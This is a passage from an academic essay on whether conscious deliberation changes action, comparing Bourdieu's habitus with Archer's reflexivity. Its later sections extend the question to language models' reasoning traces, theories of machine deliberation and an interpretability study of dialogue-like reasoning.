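Other sociologists accept the link between crisis and reflection but argue that crises have become common. Adams reports Lois McNay's view that people now move so often between fields, Bourdieu's term for areas of social life with their own stakes, that mismatches between habitus and field are much more routine than Bourdieu allowed. Bourdieu knew such mismatches from his own social ascent. Carrigan, drawing on Sam Friedman's work on social mobility, notes in *An Archerian reading of Bourdieu* that Bourdieu discussed their effects when writing about himself but gave them only a marginal place when analysing other people's lives.

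Carrigan suggests that Archer's claim about the decline of routine could be translated into Bourdieu's terms by saying that hysteresis has become normal. He warns that this glosses over other differences, such as Archer's preference for the word "routine", which does not imply that society gets inside people. The translation is useful because it shows that Archer and Bourdieu both expect people to deliberate more when established ways of acting fail them. Archer, whom Carrigan quotes, credits the earlier American pragmatists with the view that inner conversation becomes important when circumstances block habitual action.

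Archer and Bourdieu still disagree about what happens once habitus no longer fits. Archer holds that people who talk over a new situation with themselves can reach a conclusion that their background did not supply, whereas Bourdieu leaves it unclear how far their reasoning escapes the habitus it replaces. Hysteresis can also leave people stuck, like the farmers of Béarn who stood at the edge of the dance floor. If hysteresis has become normal, more people should be stuck as well as more people planning, and which they do may depend on money and security, as it did in Algeria. Carrigan accepts that not everyone becomes more reflexive under the new conditions, and says that Archer's modes of reflexivity are meant to capture this variation.

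### What the crisis passage predicts

On the usual reading, the crisis passage implies that conscious reasoning affects what people do only where routine fails. Elsewhere, people may still reason, but they would have done the same thing without it. On an ordinary morning, a clerk who commutes by train may compare two departures and then catch the one she always catches. If the railway closes her line for good, her reasoning may determine whether she moves house or changes jobs, provided she has some savings and time to look around. Without them, she may just take the bus and keep arriving late.

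To test this, researchers would need a way to identify a misfit without looking at whether people deliberated. Otherwise they could count every case in which reasoning made a difference as a crisis, and the prediction could never fail. They would also need to know what the same people would have done without reasoning, which Bourdieu could not find out in Algeria or Béarn.

Chess counts against the strict version of the prediction, in which reasoning changes nothing when people's dispositions fit their situation. In a weaker version, reasoning changes what people do more often as the fit gets worse, provided they have the means to reason. If the weaker version also holds for language models, a reasoning trace should change the answer mainly on problems the model handles badly without one.

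## Whether reflexivity is itself a disposition

People may learn to reflect much as they learn good manners. A child whose parents always ask her to explain her choices, or whose family moves every two years, might grow up thinking through matters that other people settle by routine. If reflexivity comes from upbringing, it seems to belong to the habitus, and Bourdieu's account seems right rather than Archer's. Several sociologists have tried to combine the two accounts. Some treat reflexivity as a disposition, and others give deliberation and disposition separate roles in producing an action.

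Much of this debate has taken place among critical realists, who hold that people and social structures each have causal powers. The Critical Realism Network's *A tale of two systems* (2018) lists Andrew Sayer and Dave Elder-Vass among those who want to reconcile Archer with Bourdieu, and Archer herself and Doug Porpora among those who don't. Archer gives the attempts three labels and thinks they all fail. In empirical combination, people sometimes act from habitus and sometimes from reflection. Hybridisation merges the two into a single concept, the reflexive habitus. Ontological and theoretical reconciliation, her label for Elder-Vass's proposal, changes both theories so that they fit together.

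### The reflexive habitus

Paul Sweetman proposed the reflexive habitus in 2003. Like McNay, he argued that the crises in which Bourdieu expected people to calculate have become normal, because jobs, communities and fashions now change before anyone can settle into them. People who have to reflect all the time end up doing it from habit. In a passage that Adams quotes, Sweetman writes that "certain forms of habitus may be inherently reflexive". Someone who has lived on short contracts since leaving school may ask herself every few months whether to retrain, without having decided to make a habit of it.

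Sweetman must therefore hold that how reflexive people are depends on the lives they have had. He says that people in menial jobs, which never demand reflexivity, are "doubly disadvantaged" because they get no chance to develop the habit. But he also describes reflexivity as a kind of self-surveillance that regulates people at work. Adams asks how anyone can lose out by escaping a new form of regulation. It seems possible, since a worker who constantly reviews her own performance may be more anxious than her colleagues but also more likely to keep her job.

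Claire Decoteau (2016) argues that everyone takes part in several fields at once, and that the habitus has layers from different periods of a person's life. In her version, reflexivity arises where the demands of two fields conflict, or where an older layer conflicts with a newer one. A nurse from a devout family, for instance, might come to see the hospital as her parents would, and her parents as her colleagues would. This implies that reflexivity occurs wherever people occupy more than one position, including in some fairly stable societies, so Decoteau doesn't need the claim that change has sped up.

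Nick Crossley describes more concretely how people could acquire such a habit. According to Bouzanis and Kemp, he argues that people who join protest movements learn to question authority and themselves, and that these ways of questioning become dispositions, which further protest strengthens. He calls the result a radical habitus.

Archer objects that Bourdieu consistently distinguished dispositions, which work half-consciously, from people's awareness of them. She also argues that people must be prepared for something. If the reflexive habitus prepares them for nothing in particular, it can't guide what they do, and the concept amounts to saying that most people expect to have to think when they meet something new, which she compares to the Scouts' motto, "Be prepared". She asks what sort of upbringing could prepare anyone for the unforeseeable. Mouzelis had suggested growing up in a religious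 community that teaches meditation, but she replies that few people grow up in one and that such communities are no model for a secular upbringing.

School arithmetic answers her question better. A child who learns long division can divide numbers she has never seen. Similarly, a habit of weighing a job's drawbacks against its benefits could help someone judge a job that did not exist when she acquired the habit. But Archer is right that the concept explains only part of what happens. It may explain why someone deliberated over a job, but not why she took it.

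Bouzanis and Kemp argue that the reflexive habitus does not follow from Bourdieu's theory. They find two incompatible accounts in his work and think supporters of the reflexive habitus have combined pieces of both. The supporters take the idea of frequent shocks from the account in which people reflect only when something disturbs them, and the idea of flexibility from the account in which habitus adapts without reflection. Neither account includes a capacity for self-examination within the habitus. Bourdieu treats habitus as the source of all the categories with which people perceive and judge, and says it operates before they reflect. Bouzanis and Kemp therefore regard a "pre-reflecting disposition to reflect" as a paradox.

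This is a persuasive reading of Bourdieu, but the paradox depends on his claim that habitus supplies all of people's thought. Without that claim, a disposition to reflect is not odd. A doctor drilled to ask what else could explain a patient's symptoms may ask the question automatically and then think hard about the answer. Sweetman could keep his idea if he gave up some of Bourdieu's. Bouzanis and Kemp might not mind, since they believe that sociologists can combine habit with self-reflection if they leave out Bourdieu's concept of habitus. They recommend the work of Norbert Wiley, who treats a person's habits as one part of the self that participates in inner dialogue.

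### Decisions that become dispositions

In *Reconciling Archer and Bourdieu in an Emergentist Theory of Action*, Elder-Vass (2007) argues that dispositions directly cause what people do, and that conscious decisions affect action by changing those dispositions beforehand. By "emergentist" he means that a person has causal powers that her parts, such as her brain cells, do not have separately. *Week 2 Action Power*, a set of lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, divides the process of deciding and acting into forming beliefs, making a decision, storing it and carrying it out.

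Suppose a clerk who commutes by train hears on Sunday evening that there will be a rail strike and decides to take the bus. On Monday she walks to the bus stop while thinking about something else. She acts from a disposition, as Bourdieu would expect, but one she formed by her own decision less than a day earlier.

Elder-Vass's theory requires concessions from both sides. Archer's followers would have to accept that no action comes directly from deliberation, however careful. Bourdieu's would have to accept that some dispositions come from people's own decisions, so past social conditions don't fully explain them. Elder-Vass says that people can sometimes evaluate their dispositions critically and modify them in the light of their experience, reasoning and values. He concludes that habitus and reflexive deliberation jointly determine most actions.

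Archer replies that Bourdieu would never have agreed. Elder-Vass relies on a sentence in *The Logic of Practice* where Bourdieu says that people who recognise only rational action and mechanical reaction cannot understand actions that are reasonable without being the product of a plan. Elder-Vass takes this to mean that Bourdieu accepted that some actions result from rational planning. Archer stresses the word "without" and says the sentence means the opposite. But Bourdieu is saying that some reasonable actions are unplanned, which doesn't imply that none are planned. Elder-Vass's reading is better, even if Archer is right that the rest of the book has little room for deliberation.

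She also finds joint determination uninformative, because it could mean that habitus and reflexivity contribute equally or that one contributes 99% and the other 1%. She thinks the need for reflexivity varies so much between kinds of activity that she calls the reconciliation formally possible but empty in practice. Her complaint is partly fair, because Elder-Vass does not specify the proportions. But Archer has not measured them either, and habitus and reflexivity can both be causes even if their contributions vary.

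Archer and Elder-Vass disagree less than their argument suggests. Archer fully endorses Elder-Vass's account for skills such as tennis and the piano, which people improve by deciding to practise. She also quotes Peirce, the source of her model of inner dialogue, as saying that controlling one's habits is close to the most important task in life. Elder-Vass thinks deliberation does roughly this when it changes people's dispositions. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a decision can also produce an action directly. It is hard to see what evidence would settle this, since a decision made a second before the action could still have worked by changing a disposition.

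### Reasoning from a social position

In 2013, David Farrugia argued that other theorists had separated reflexivity from habitus too sharply. He describes reflexivity as a form of practical understanding. When people ask what it makes sense for them to do, they answer from a feeling for what is possible and where people like them belong, which they have acquired by living in a particular part of society. He takes an example from Crossley, that even philosophers have to absorb the assumptions of their subject before they can reflect on it.

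One of Farrugia's main examples comes from research by Diane Reay and colleagues on working-class students in Britain who were choosing a university. Many had offers from elite universities but picked less prestigious ones, where they expected to feel more comfortable. They had thought about the choice at length, and much of their thinking was about where people from their background would fit in.

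This is good evidence that class affects what people consider when they deliberate. It doesn't show that deliberation made no difference, because nobody knows what these students would have done without it. Some might have accepted the most famous name on the list, and others might never have applied. Farrugia does not claim that reflection has no effect. He describes young working-class men who moved into hospitality when they could no longer get the kind of work their fathers did. They still thought some jobs were for men, but they came to include cooking among them because it required endurance and technical skill, and they left waiting at tables to women.

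Farrugia's view implies that people always reason from within a social position, but it is compatible with their reasoning changing what they do.

Sayer and Steve Fleetwood defend the more modest position that Archer calls empirical combination. Sayer notes that when new occupations appear, young people from privileged families approach them with the same confidence and sense of entitlement that their parents brought to older ones. Habitus can therefore help people even in situations their parents never faced. Archer replies that only research can establish how much of the influence of family upbringing has survived, and that class may matter less than religion, politics or native language. When she showed her students figures on children with four or six parents through remarriage, one answered, "Well, they're all middle class, aren't they?" Archer is right that this assumption needs defending,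 but so does her own belief that upbringing has lost its influence, and she would have to explain cases like Sayer's.

Adams is more interested in what he calls post-reflexive choice, or whether people can act on their conclusions, than in where reflexivity comes from. He cites a study by Mitchell and Green of young working-class mothers in a place they call Townsville. The women reflected on their lives and wanted more varied leisure, but they mostly stayed at home watching television or reading because they lacked childcare and money. Reflection had changed what they wanted but had little effect on what they did, so an observer who saw only their evenings might have attributed their behaviour to habit.

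### The reading without a causal claim

Sociologists on both sides usually assume Bourdieu thought that habitus, rather than conscious thought, causes most of what people do. Mead argues that Bourdieu need not have made any claim about which of the two causes most action. *The Craft of Sociology*, which Bourdieu co-wrote, sets out a "principle of non-consciousness", under which sociologists should not treat people's own intentions as a full explanation of what their actions mean. The book calls this a rule of method and warns against turning it into a theory of human nature.

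Mead's discussion of what Bourdieu called reconversion shows how people's intentions can differ from the social meaning of their actions. People sometimes give up one kind of asset for another to protect their social position. A shopkeeping family that expects to lose trade might sell the shop and pay for the children to become accountants. The family may have argued about this for months and may feel they are starting a completely different life, but to a sociologist they have stayed where they were relative to everyone else. Whether deliberation changed what they did therefore depends on whether a researcher measures occupation or rank.

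Mead admits that Bourdieu did not always follow the rule and sometimes argued directly against theories that give conscious choice a large role. On Mead's reading, however, calling reflexivity a disposition would describe how it relates to a person's position but would not establish what effects it has. That would take evidence about what people say, what they are inclined to do and what they later do.

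### A test with American teenagers

The sociologist Stephen Vaisey (2009) collected evidence of roughly this kind in *Motivation and Justification*. He suggested that culture works on a practical, largely automatic level, which moves people to act, and on a level of talk, where people give reasons, often after the event. Many sociologists of culture had thought that people use moral ideas mainly to justify what they have already done. Vaisey borrowed the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's image of conscious reasoning as a rider on an elephant, with only limited control over where the elephant goes.

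Vaisey used the National Study of Youth and Religion, a telephone survey of 3,290 Americans aged 13 to 17. Researchers first surveyed them in 2002 and 2003 and followed up in 2005. In the first survey, they asked the teenagers how they would decide what to do if unsure what was right. The possible answers were to do what made them happy, do what would help them get ahead, follow the advice of an adult they respected, or do what they thought God or scripture told them. The researchers also interviewed 267 of the teenagers at length.

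In the interviews, the teenagers mostly could not state clear principles behind their moral judgements. Yet the answers they had picked from the list strongly predicted the behaviour they reported in the later survey, including misconduct such as cheating and drug use. Vaisey compared an interview to describing a suspect to a police artist, and the survey question to picking the suspect out of a line-up, since people can often recognise a face they could not describe.

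The result counts against the view that people use moral ideas only to excuse their behaviour, because the teenagers chose their answers years before the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that automatic dispositions cause conduct. A teenager's religious community might lead her both to choose the answer about God and to avoid drugs, and statistical adjustment for background can remove only the influences that the survey measured. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan (2014) criticise sociologists more generally for inferring behaviour from what people say about themselves. Their criticism applies here because the teenagers reported their own conduct. Vaisey replied that survey answers often predict behaviour.

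Others have questioned whether his two measures correspond to the two levels. Allison Pugh (2013), in *What Good Are Interviews for Thinking about Culture?*, argues that skilled interviewers can learn about feelings people never state as a principle from cues such as jokes, hesitations and contradictions. If so, interviews reveal more than conscious justification. Andrew Miles and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Automatic Cognition*, tested several ways of measuring automatic responses and got more consistent results from a task in which people judge unfamiliar symbols after briefly seeing a picture than from multiple-choice questions like Vaisey's.

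The survey question was also about how the teenagers would *decide* when they were unsure. Someone who answers that she would follow scripture may be reporting a rule she uses when she deliberates, or even what Archer calls an ultimate concern. Archer could therefore accept Vaisey's finding and say that people act on what they care about, whether or not they can explain it to an interviewer. The study did not compare how the same teenagers acted with and without thinking first, so it can't show that their thinking had no effect on what they did. It does show that people can be bad at explaining their morals and still have morals that predict their behaviour.

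### The argument from learned origin

People who believe that reflexivity belongs to the habitus often infer that reflecting cannot change what people's past disposes them to do. They reason that if people learned to reflect, then reflecting is just one more thing their past makes them do.

Even if reflexivity is a learned disposition, it can still change what a person does. A doctor who has learned to ask what else could explain a patient's symptoms may first think of flu, then ask her question and order a test for malaria. Her training explains why she asked, but if she had not asked, she would have sent the patient home.

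The inference seems stronger than it is because it doesn't distinguish between a person's dispositions. The doctor has at least two that matter here, a tendency to settle on the most common illness and a tendency to question her first idea, and the second can override the first. Archer distinguishes theorists who think habit and reflexivity conflict from those who think reflexivity rests on habit, and she treats these as rival views. Both are true of the doctor, because her habit of questioning allows her to resist another habit.

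A follower of Bourdieu could fall back on the narrower claim that reflection only carries out what a person's whole set of dispositions already contained. This is harder to refute, but it overlooks the facts people reason about. Two clerks with the same upbringing may both have learned to add up the cost of moving before they accept a job in another city. If one finds a cheap flat and the other doesn't, they may decide differently. They both learned to do the sum from their upbringing, but they had to find out the rent for themselves. One could still say that both clerks are disposed to accept if the rent is low and refuse if it is high, but that claim no longer conflicts with Archer's view that deliberation changes what people do.

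Learned reflection can also be useless. Someone may have learned from a parent to list pros and cons, and do so faithfully before choosing what she was always going to choose. Her list was learned, as the doctor's question was, but it has no effect on the decision. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to find out what would have happened without the reflection, and the same is true of a language model's reasoning trace.

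Where people learned to reflect matters more for what their reflection leaves out. They learned which questions to ask in that setting, and may keep asking the same ones after they move. A doctor who trained where malaria never occurs may ask what else could be causing a fever, go through every possibility she knows, and still send home a patient who has malaria.

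## Theories of machine deliberation: learned habit, or a subject with concerns

A doctor's habit of asking what else could explain a fever is learned, and it can still change what she prescribes. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, model a person as something like a language model and treat all human deliberation, however careful, as a pattern learned from a culture. In her last papers, Archer asked what a robot would need to be a person, and concluded that it could hold an internal conversation if it also had concerns.

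### People as pattern completers

Leibo and colleagues theorize that a person predicts what someone like her would do in a situation like this one and then does it, much as an actor improvises in a role. Their theory leaves out preferences, whereas economists usually model a person as choosing whatever best satisfies her preferences. Leibo and colleagues list Bourdieu's habitus among earlier accounts of how individuals and societies form each other.

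The person makes an observation o, and her mind then produces a series of intermediate items z₁ to z_K, which may be memories, thoughts or plans. Each item depends on everything before it, and the action a comes last:

p(z_k | o, z₁, …, z_{k−1}) for each item, then p(a | o, z₁, …, z_K)

Here p is a pattern-completing network, which Leibo and colleagues treat as a language model. A reasoning model's prompt, trace and action are arranged in the same way, except that some of the theory's intermediate items come from a separate memory.

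Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. She will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. She needs no memory to keep her from eating the plate, because the network's weights already contain that common sense. She would try to eat it only if she had an explicit memory that this particular plate is edible.

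Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit if people can state it, like a law, and implicit if they follow it but can't state it precisely, like how far to stand from a stranger. An explicit norm affects what someone does only when she recalls it, which adds it to the context for her next step. Implicit norms are in the weights and affect what she does whether or not she thinks of them. Repetition gradually turns explicit norms into implicit ones. For example, a new receptionist has to remember that visitors sign the book, but after a year she hands them the pen without thinking about it.

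People also learn ways of reasoning. Someone may work through a choice by asking what her options are, what would follow from each, and which is worth most. Or she may ask what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does. Leibo and colleagues call these sequences of questions decision logics. They regard the calculating one as a norm of particular communities, such as economists, who reject papers that break its rules. Archer might claim that people literally put these questions to themselves, but Leibo and colleagues don't.

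A long deliberation begins, on this account, when the network gives substantial probability to several continuations that can't all be right. The person experiences this as conflict or uncertainty. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

If two answers each have a probability of 50%, the entropy H is 1 bit. If one has 95% and the other 5%, H is about 0.29 bits. Deliberating means generating a long chain of intermediate steps until one answer stands out, which Leibo and colleagues call "a specific, learned habit of thought". Many psychologists attribute quick and considered answers to two systems in the mind. Leibo and colleagues explain both with one network, which produces quick answers through short chains and considered ones through long chains.

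The theory resembles Bourdieu's idea that calculation may take over when habitus no longer fits, and it adds a sign of misfit that doesn't depend on whether anyone deliberated. That sign is entropy, which researchers can measure in a language model before it writes a trace. But entropy shows only whether a model's dispositions conflict, and they may all favor something false. Don Quixote, for example, has no doubt that the windmills are giants. A model that gives a wrong answer 99% probability has very low entropy, so under the theory nothing would prompt it to deliberate just when deliberation would help most. Developers of reasoning models partly avoid this problem by training the models to write traces routinely.

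### The bat and the ball

Leibo and colleagues illustrate long and short chains with a puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If b is the price of the ball in dollars,

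b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2b = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

In the theory, "10 cents" is a short and highly probable completion. Leibo and colleagues suggest that it may come from an implicit norm for simple subtraction problems, which this puzzle closely resembles. The correct answer comes from a longer chain in which the person decides to work step by step, sets up the two equations and solves them. Psychologists have found that people who give the intuitive answer to such puzzles often sense a conflict with the correct one. The theory explains this by supposing that the wording also brings the equation to mind, so both answers have some probability.

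The example is hard to reconcile with their claim that "you cannot reason your way out of a position maintained in an implicit norm." They think only repetition changes implicit norms, while reasoning has more power over explicit ones. Someone who feels obliged to give money to the distant poor, for instance, may talk herself out of it by reflecting that richer people don't give. But if "10 cents" comes from an implicit norm, anyone who works out that the ball costs 5 cents has reasoned her way out of one.

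Leibo and colleagues could reply that the norm persists after reasoning. Someone who has solved the puzzle may be tempted to answer 10 cents again next week, and a language model has the same weights after writing a trace as before. That is true, but their claim is then about how long dispositions last, and reasoning can still change the answer. Their evidence from AI supports only this weaker claim. They point out that changing a model's weights produces more robust behaviour than prompting it, but prompts still often work. They also write that people can deliberately modify automatic behaviour by attending to explicit rules, and Alice's edible plate would be an example.

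Habitus theorists could instead say that the long chain is also an implicit norm, because schools drill pupils in algebra until it becomes automatic, and that one trained habit has simply overridden another. This repeats the argument from learned origin. The solver's schooling explains why she set up the equations, but without them she would have given the wrong answer, 10 cents.

Their claim is more plausible for norms that nobody can check. Anyone who adds up the two prices will see that 10 cents is wrong. But no calculation can prove someone wrong for feeling that a stranger is standing too close, and she will probably stay uncomfortable even if she accepts that the proper distance is a matter of convention. Reasoning may therefore override trained dispositions often in arithmetic but seldom in manners. Researchers can test this on language models by looking at each kind of task separately.

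### Reasoning in the service of an identity

Long chains of reasoning can also make answers worse. Leibo and colleagues take their example from experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues on motivated numeracy, the tendency for people's politics to affect how they handle numbers. Participants had to say what a table of results from a fictional study showed. The study was about something neutral, such as a skin cream, or something political, such as gun control. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that a quick look suggested the wrong conclusion.

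Suppose that crime fell in 200 cities with a gun ban and rose in 100, and that it fell in 90 cities without a ban and rose in 30. Crime fell in far more cities with the ban, but in a higher proportion of those without it (75% against 67%). Leibo and colleagues imagined the train of thought of a gun control supporter who sees a table like this. She notices that crime fell in most cities with the ban, which fits what she believes. She works out the ratios to check, and finds that the cities without a ban did better. She suspects that she has misread the numbers. Then she reasons that the two groups of cities were probably different to begin with, so comparing ratios isn't valid. She decides that the larger number of improved cities is a better guide, and concludes that the ban worked.

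Her worry about the two groups is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the raw numbers as to the ratios, and she raises it only against the result she dislikes. Kahan and colleagues found that skill with numbers can make people more biased on political versions of the task. Leibo and colleagues explain that skilled people are better equipped to rationalise.

Her reasoning fails the opposition test because she ended with the answer she would have given at a glance. The content of her reasoning may still have mattered. If someone had interrupted her just after she worked out the ratios, she might well have given the opposite answer, and she needed more reasoning to return to the intuitive one.

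The train of thought is invented, so it can't show how often anyone reasons this way. But Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment on moral judgement by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, in which a distracting task removed the effects of rationalisation but didn't change the judgements. In those cases the reasoning was probably post-hoc. Experimenters have directly measured how longer reasoning affects bias in language models, which is a separate question.

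Leibo and colleagues argue for their theory mainly on grounds of simplicity. It relies on a single mechanism, and nobody has to specify in advance what people want. But the theory still depends on those wants, since the network learns them from a vast record of what people have said and done. The theory also cannot be used to show that language models deliberate as people do, because it is built on the assumption that people work like language models.

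### Social class in the weights

Leibo and colleagues also assume that adults who share a language and culture have nearly the same network and differ mainly in what they remember. Bourdieu would object that people from different classes have different dispositions. Class differences do appear in what language models write. For *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, Rama and Airoldi (2025) conducted 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika after asking them to play people such as a construction worker, a hairdresser or a humanities professor. The tastes and lifestyles the chatbots described varied with class in regular ways, which Rama and Airoldi interpret as habitus. Airoldi had earlier used "machine habitus" to mean the cultural dispositions that algorithms acquire from data about people.

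The interviews show that chatbots have absorbed common associations between jobs and tastes. But a chatbot can play both a hairdresser and a professor of literature on request, while few hairdressers could pass as a professor of literature. If a chatbot has a habitus of its own, it should show in whatever stays the same across the roles it plays.

*From Bias to Social Epistemology*, a conference paper from August 2026, applies a similar idea to reasoning traces. In the study, GPT and Gemini answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, while playing various kinds of people and reasoning in writing. The paper treats the traces as samples of the standard explanations that circulate in a society, and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. Mead's reading of Bourdieu likewise uses habitus to interpret conduct without saying what causes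 it. For example, a trace could be good evidence of how Americans explain poverty without affecting the answer that follows it.

### Archer on artificial persons

Archer died in May 2023 (Donati, 2024, *What is a person?*), before developers had released reasoning models. She had in mind robots that could use language, learn, correct their errors and adapt their own software. In a 2021 chapter on friendship between humans and robots, she argues that a person needs a first-person perspective, reflexivity, concerns and a body, though the body doesn't have to be human. In an interview published as *Contributions to realist social theory* (Archer and Morgan, 2020), she says the body need not even be organic.

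She took the idea of a first-person perspective from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker and considers reflexivity a more demanding requirement. Concerns give a reflexive being a reason to do one thing rather than another.

Archer's opponents say a machine has no "I", so its thoughts have no self to refer back to and nothing can matter to it. Archer answers that a machine's "I" might develop late. On her account, a child first gets a sense of self by acting on the world, and only later sees herself as part of a "we". A machine could instead begin with the "we", by working on something with a human, and learn from that to distinguish its own part.

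Archer imagines a researcher, Homer, who is studying a lethal tumour with Ali, a robot assistant provided by his grant. At first Ali only does computations on large data sets. When they realise that they also need qualitative evidence, which Ali lacks the software to analyse, Ali takes responsibility for identifying suitable programs. As Homer asks for more, Ali works out which parts of itself it can rewrite and which tasks are beyond it. Archer contrasts Ali, which she says is aware of changes it has made to itself, with a thermostat, which reacts to changes in the room.

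Archer sees no reason in principle why a machine that can use language could not be reflexive, although many people regard consciousness as a barrier no machine can cross. She argues that in internal conversation people take turns as speaker and listener, and that a machine that can use language can do both. Following the American psychologist William James, she adds that people review the words in which they answer themselves, keep those that fit and try again when they don't.

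A reasoning model fits this description rather well, since it continues from its own words and often rejects what it has just written. But the description is too easy to satisfy, because a ten-line program that printed a question, read it back in and printed a reply would also fit it. For Archer, inner talk is reflexive only when it is about the speaker's own situation, so her case for artificial persons depends largely on whether a machine could have concerns.

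### What a model could be concerned about

Archer does not require a subject to have emotions. She had earlier defined emotions as commentaries on people's concerns, but she observes that people keep spare light bulbs and check warranties without feeling anything. She also says that a photograph of a dead baby on an Aegean beach moved many people to tears but did not lead them to do anything for asylum seekers. She does not require that pain or colour feel a certain way from the inside, either. In the interview with Morgan, she points out that people can't share such sensations with one another either, so nobody can say that human pains are alike and a machine's would be different.

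What matters to a being depends partly on how it is built. People have reason to fear icy water, and a robot has reason to avoid rust, metal fatigue and long power cuts. Archer remarks that electronic devices already signal when they need charging, but nobody supposes that a phone minds running down, so detecting a need is little evidence of caring about it. In Archer's story of Ali, Ali wanted to help Homer solve the problem, on which its "employment" depended, though it had no interest in whether humanity would benefit. The story does not prove much either, because it assumes that a machine can want something.

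An instruction to a language model can look like a concern. Leibo and colleagues describe a prompt that gives the goal of maximising quarterly profits, which the network completes with the kind of actions profit-seeking managers take. But the goal is only part of the context, and a user can change the behaviour by typing in a different goal, whereas people don't usually give up an ultimate concern so easily.

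A tendency that training has put in the weights comes closer to being a concern. Suppose a model protects users' private data whatever role a prompt gives it, and puts this ahead of finishing its task. When the two conflict, it searches in its reasoning trace for another way to do the task. This tendency lasts, takes priority over others, and leads to something like a project, as Archer expects of a concern. To test whether the reasoning depends on the tendency, researchers could retrain the model to give privacy less weight and see whether it then reaches different conclusions in its traces from the same facts.

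Many philosophers would still say that nothing matters to this model. Archer cannot easily agree, because she has already set aside emotion and felt experience, the most obvious ways to tell a concern from a strong and lasting disposition. She could say that a concern must belong to someone who recognises it as her own. But a model's statement that it cares about privacy is poor evidence of such recognition, because the model learned to write from people who do care about things.

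Leibo and colleagues would call the same tendency an implicit norm. For them, someone who thinks of herself as the kind of person who likes rock music is inferring this from her past experience and the groups she belongs to, rather than reporting a preference that was there all along. Archer's theory, by contrast, requires concerns that precede the action and explain it. Farrugia and Woodman object that Archer can't say where people's concerns come from. For language models this is easy to answer, since a model's lasting tendencies come from training, but that answer fits Leibo and colleagues' account better than Archer's.

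Ali also differs from an ordinary reasoning model because it keeps learning and has records of how it has changed itself. A language model loses anything it concludes about itself when the conversation ends, unless developers give it a memory, whereas the people Archer interviewed had revised their projects over many years. Three months after Archer died, the Critical Realism Network's *CFP The Realist Approach to AI* (2023) invited experts to extend her arguments to the AI systems of the day.

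### Dreyfus and the body

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a career-long critic of AI research, would have rejected Archer's argument because of its claim about bodies. Ábrahám (2025), in *Personhood in the digital realm*, reports that Dreyfus considered human thought inseparable from the human body and everyday practice. People find their way around, use tools and deal with one another before they theorise about the world, and their explicit thinking depends on these skills, much as it depends on practical sense for Bourdieu. On this view, a model might write a flawless deliberation about whether to move house without the practical grasp of homes and neighbourhoods that gives such a deliberation its meaning.

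Dreyfus directed his best-known criticism at programs that worked from facts and explicit rules, and wrote in 1992 that this line of research had reached a dead end. Language models largely escape that criticism because nobody writes down rules for choosing their words, and they learn something more like a skill from examples. His argument that understanding depends on having a body still applies to them, since most of what they know about icy water, for example, comes from people's descriptions.

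Ábrahám's comparison also reveals a difficulty for Archer. Like Dreyfus, she gave people's practical dealings with the world priority over language, and she traced self-consciousness to those dealings. For robots, she reverses the order and relies on conversation and shared work. She may be right that a machine could develop differently from a child, but the story of Homer and Ali is weak evidence for it. Her requirement of a body is also hard to apply to a language model, which can move from one set of computers to another. Unlike a robot that rusts, the model loses no part of itself when its operator replaces a faulty server.

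### Dialogue inside reasoning traces

Language models' reasoning traces often read like conversations. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. One of them, the sociologist James Evans, also worked on the theory of Leibo and colleagues. They collected traces for 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with models from the same families that developers had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length.

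Kim and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four kinds of conversational behaviour in the traces: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. After they controlled for the problem and the length of the trace, DeepSeek-R1's traces were still about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts of perspective. For QwQ-32B the gaps were 46 and 38 points. DeepSeek-R1's traces also contained more dialogue on harder problems, where both Archer and Bourdieu would expect people to deliberate most.

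Gemini then divided the traces into separate voices. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire. Gemini found seven perspectives in it, including one that proposed new phrasings and one that objected when a phrasing added something not in the original. To check the method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But those debates had several speakers, so the check does not show how often Gemini would mistake a single careful writer, who also raises doubts and answers them, for several people.

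Kim and colleagues then used steering to test whether a direction in a model's activations causes a behaviour. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and steering adds a chosen direction to them. The researchers used a smaller model that imitates DeepSeek-R1. A tool called a sparse autoencoder had separated its activations into 32,768 features, and they picked one that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!". They gave the model 1,024 arithmetic puzzles from the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

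| Steering of the surprise feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the surprise feature also produced more of all four conversational behaviours. Steering a random conversational feature helped only about 4 percentage points more than steering a random feature of another kind, so most of the gain was particular to surprise. But strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle, and a model that checks more will find more mistakes whether or not it is holding a conversation. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the effect to checking and similar strategies, and most of it to the feature directly. The direct part, however, is just the effect left over after their statistical model accounted for the strategies they counted.

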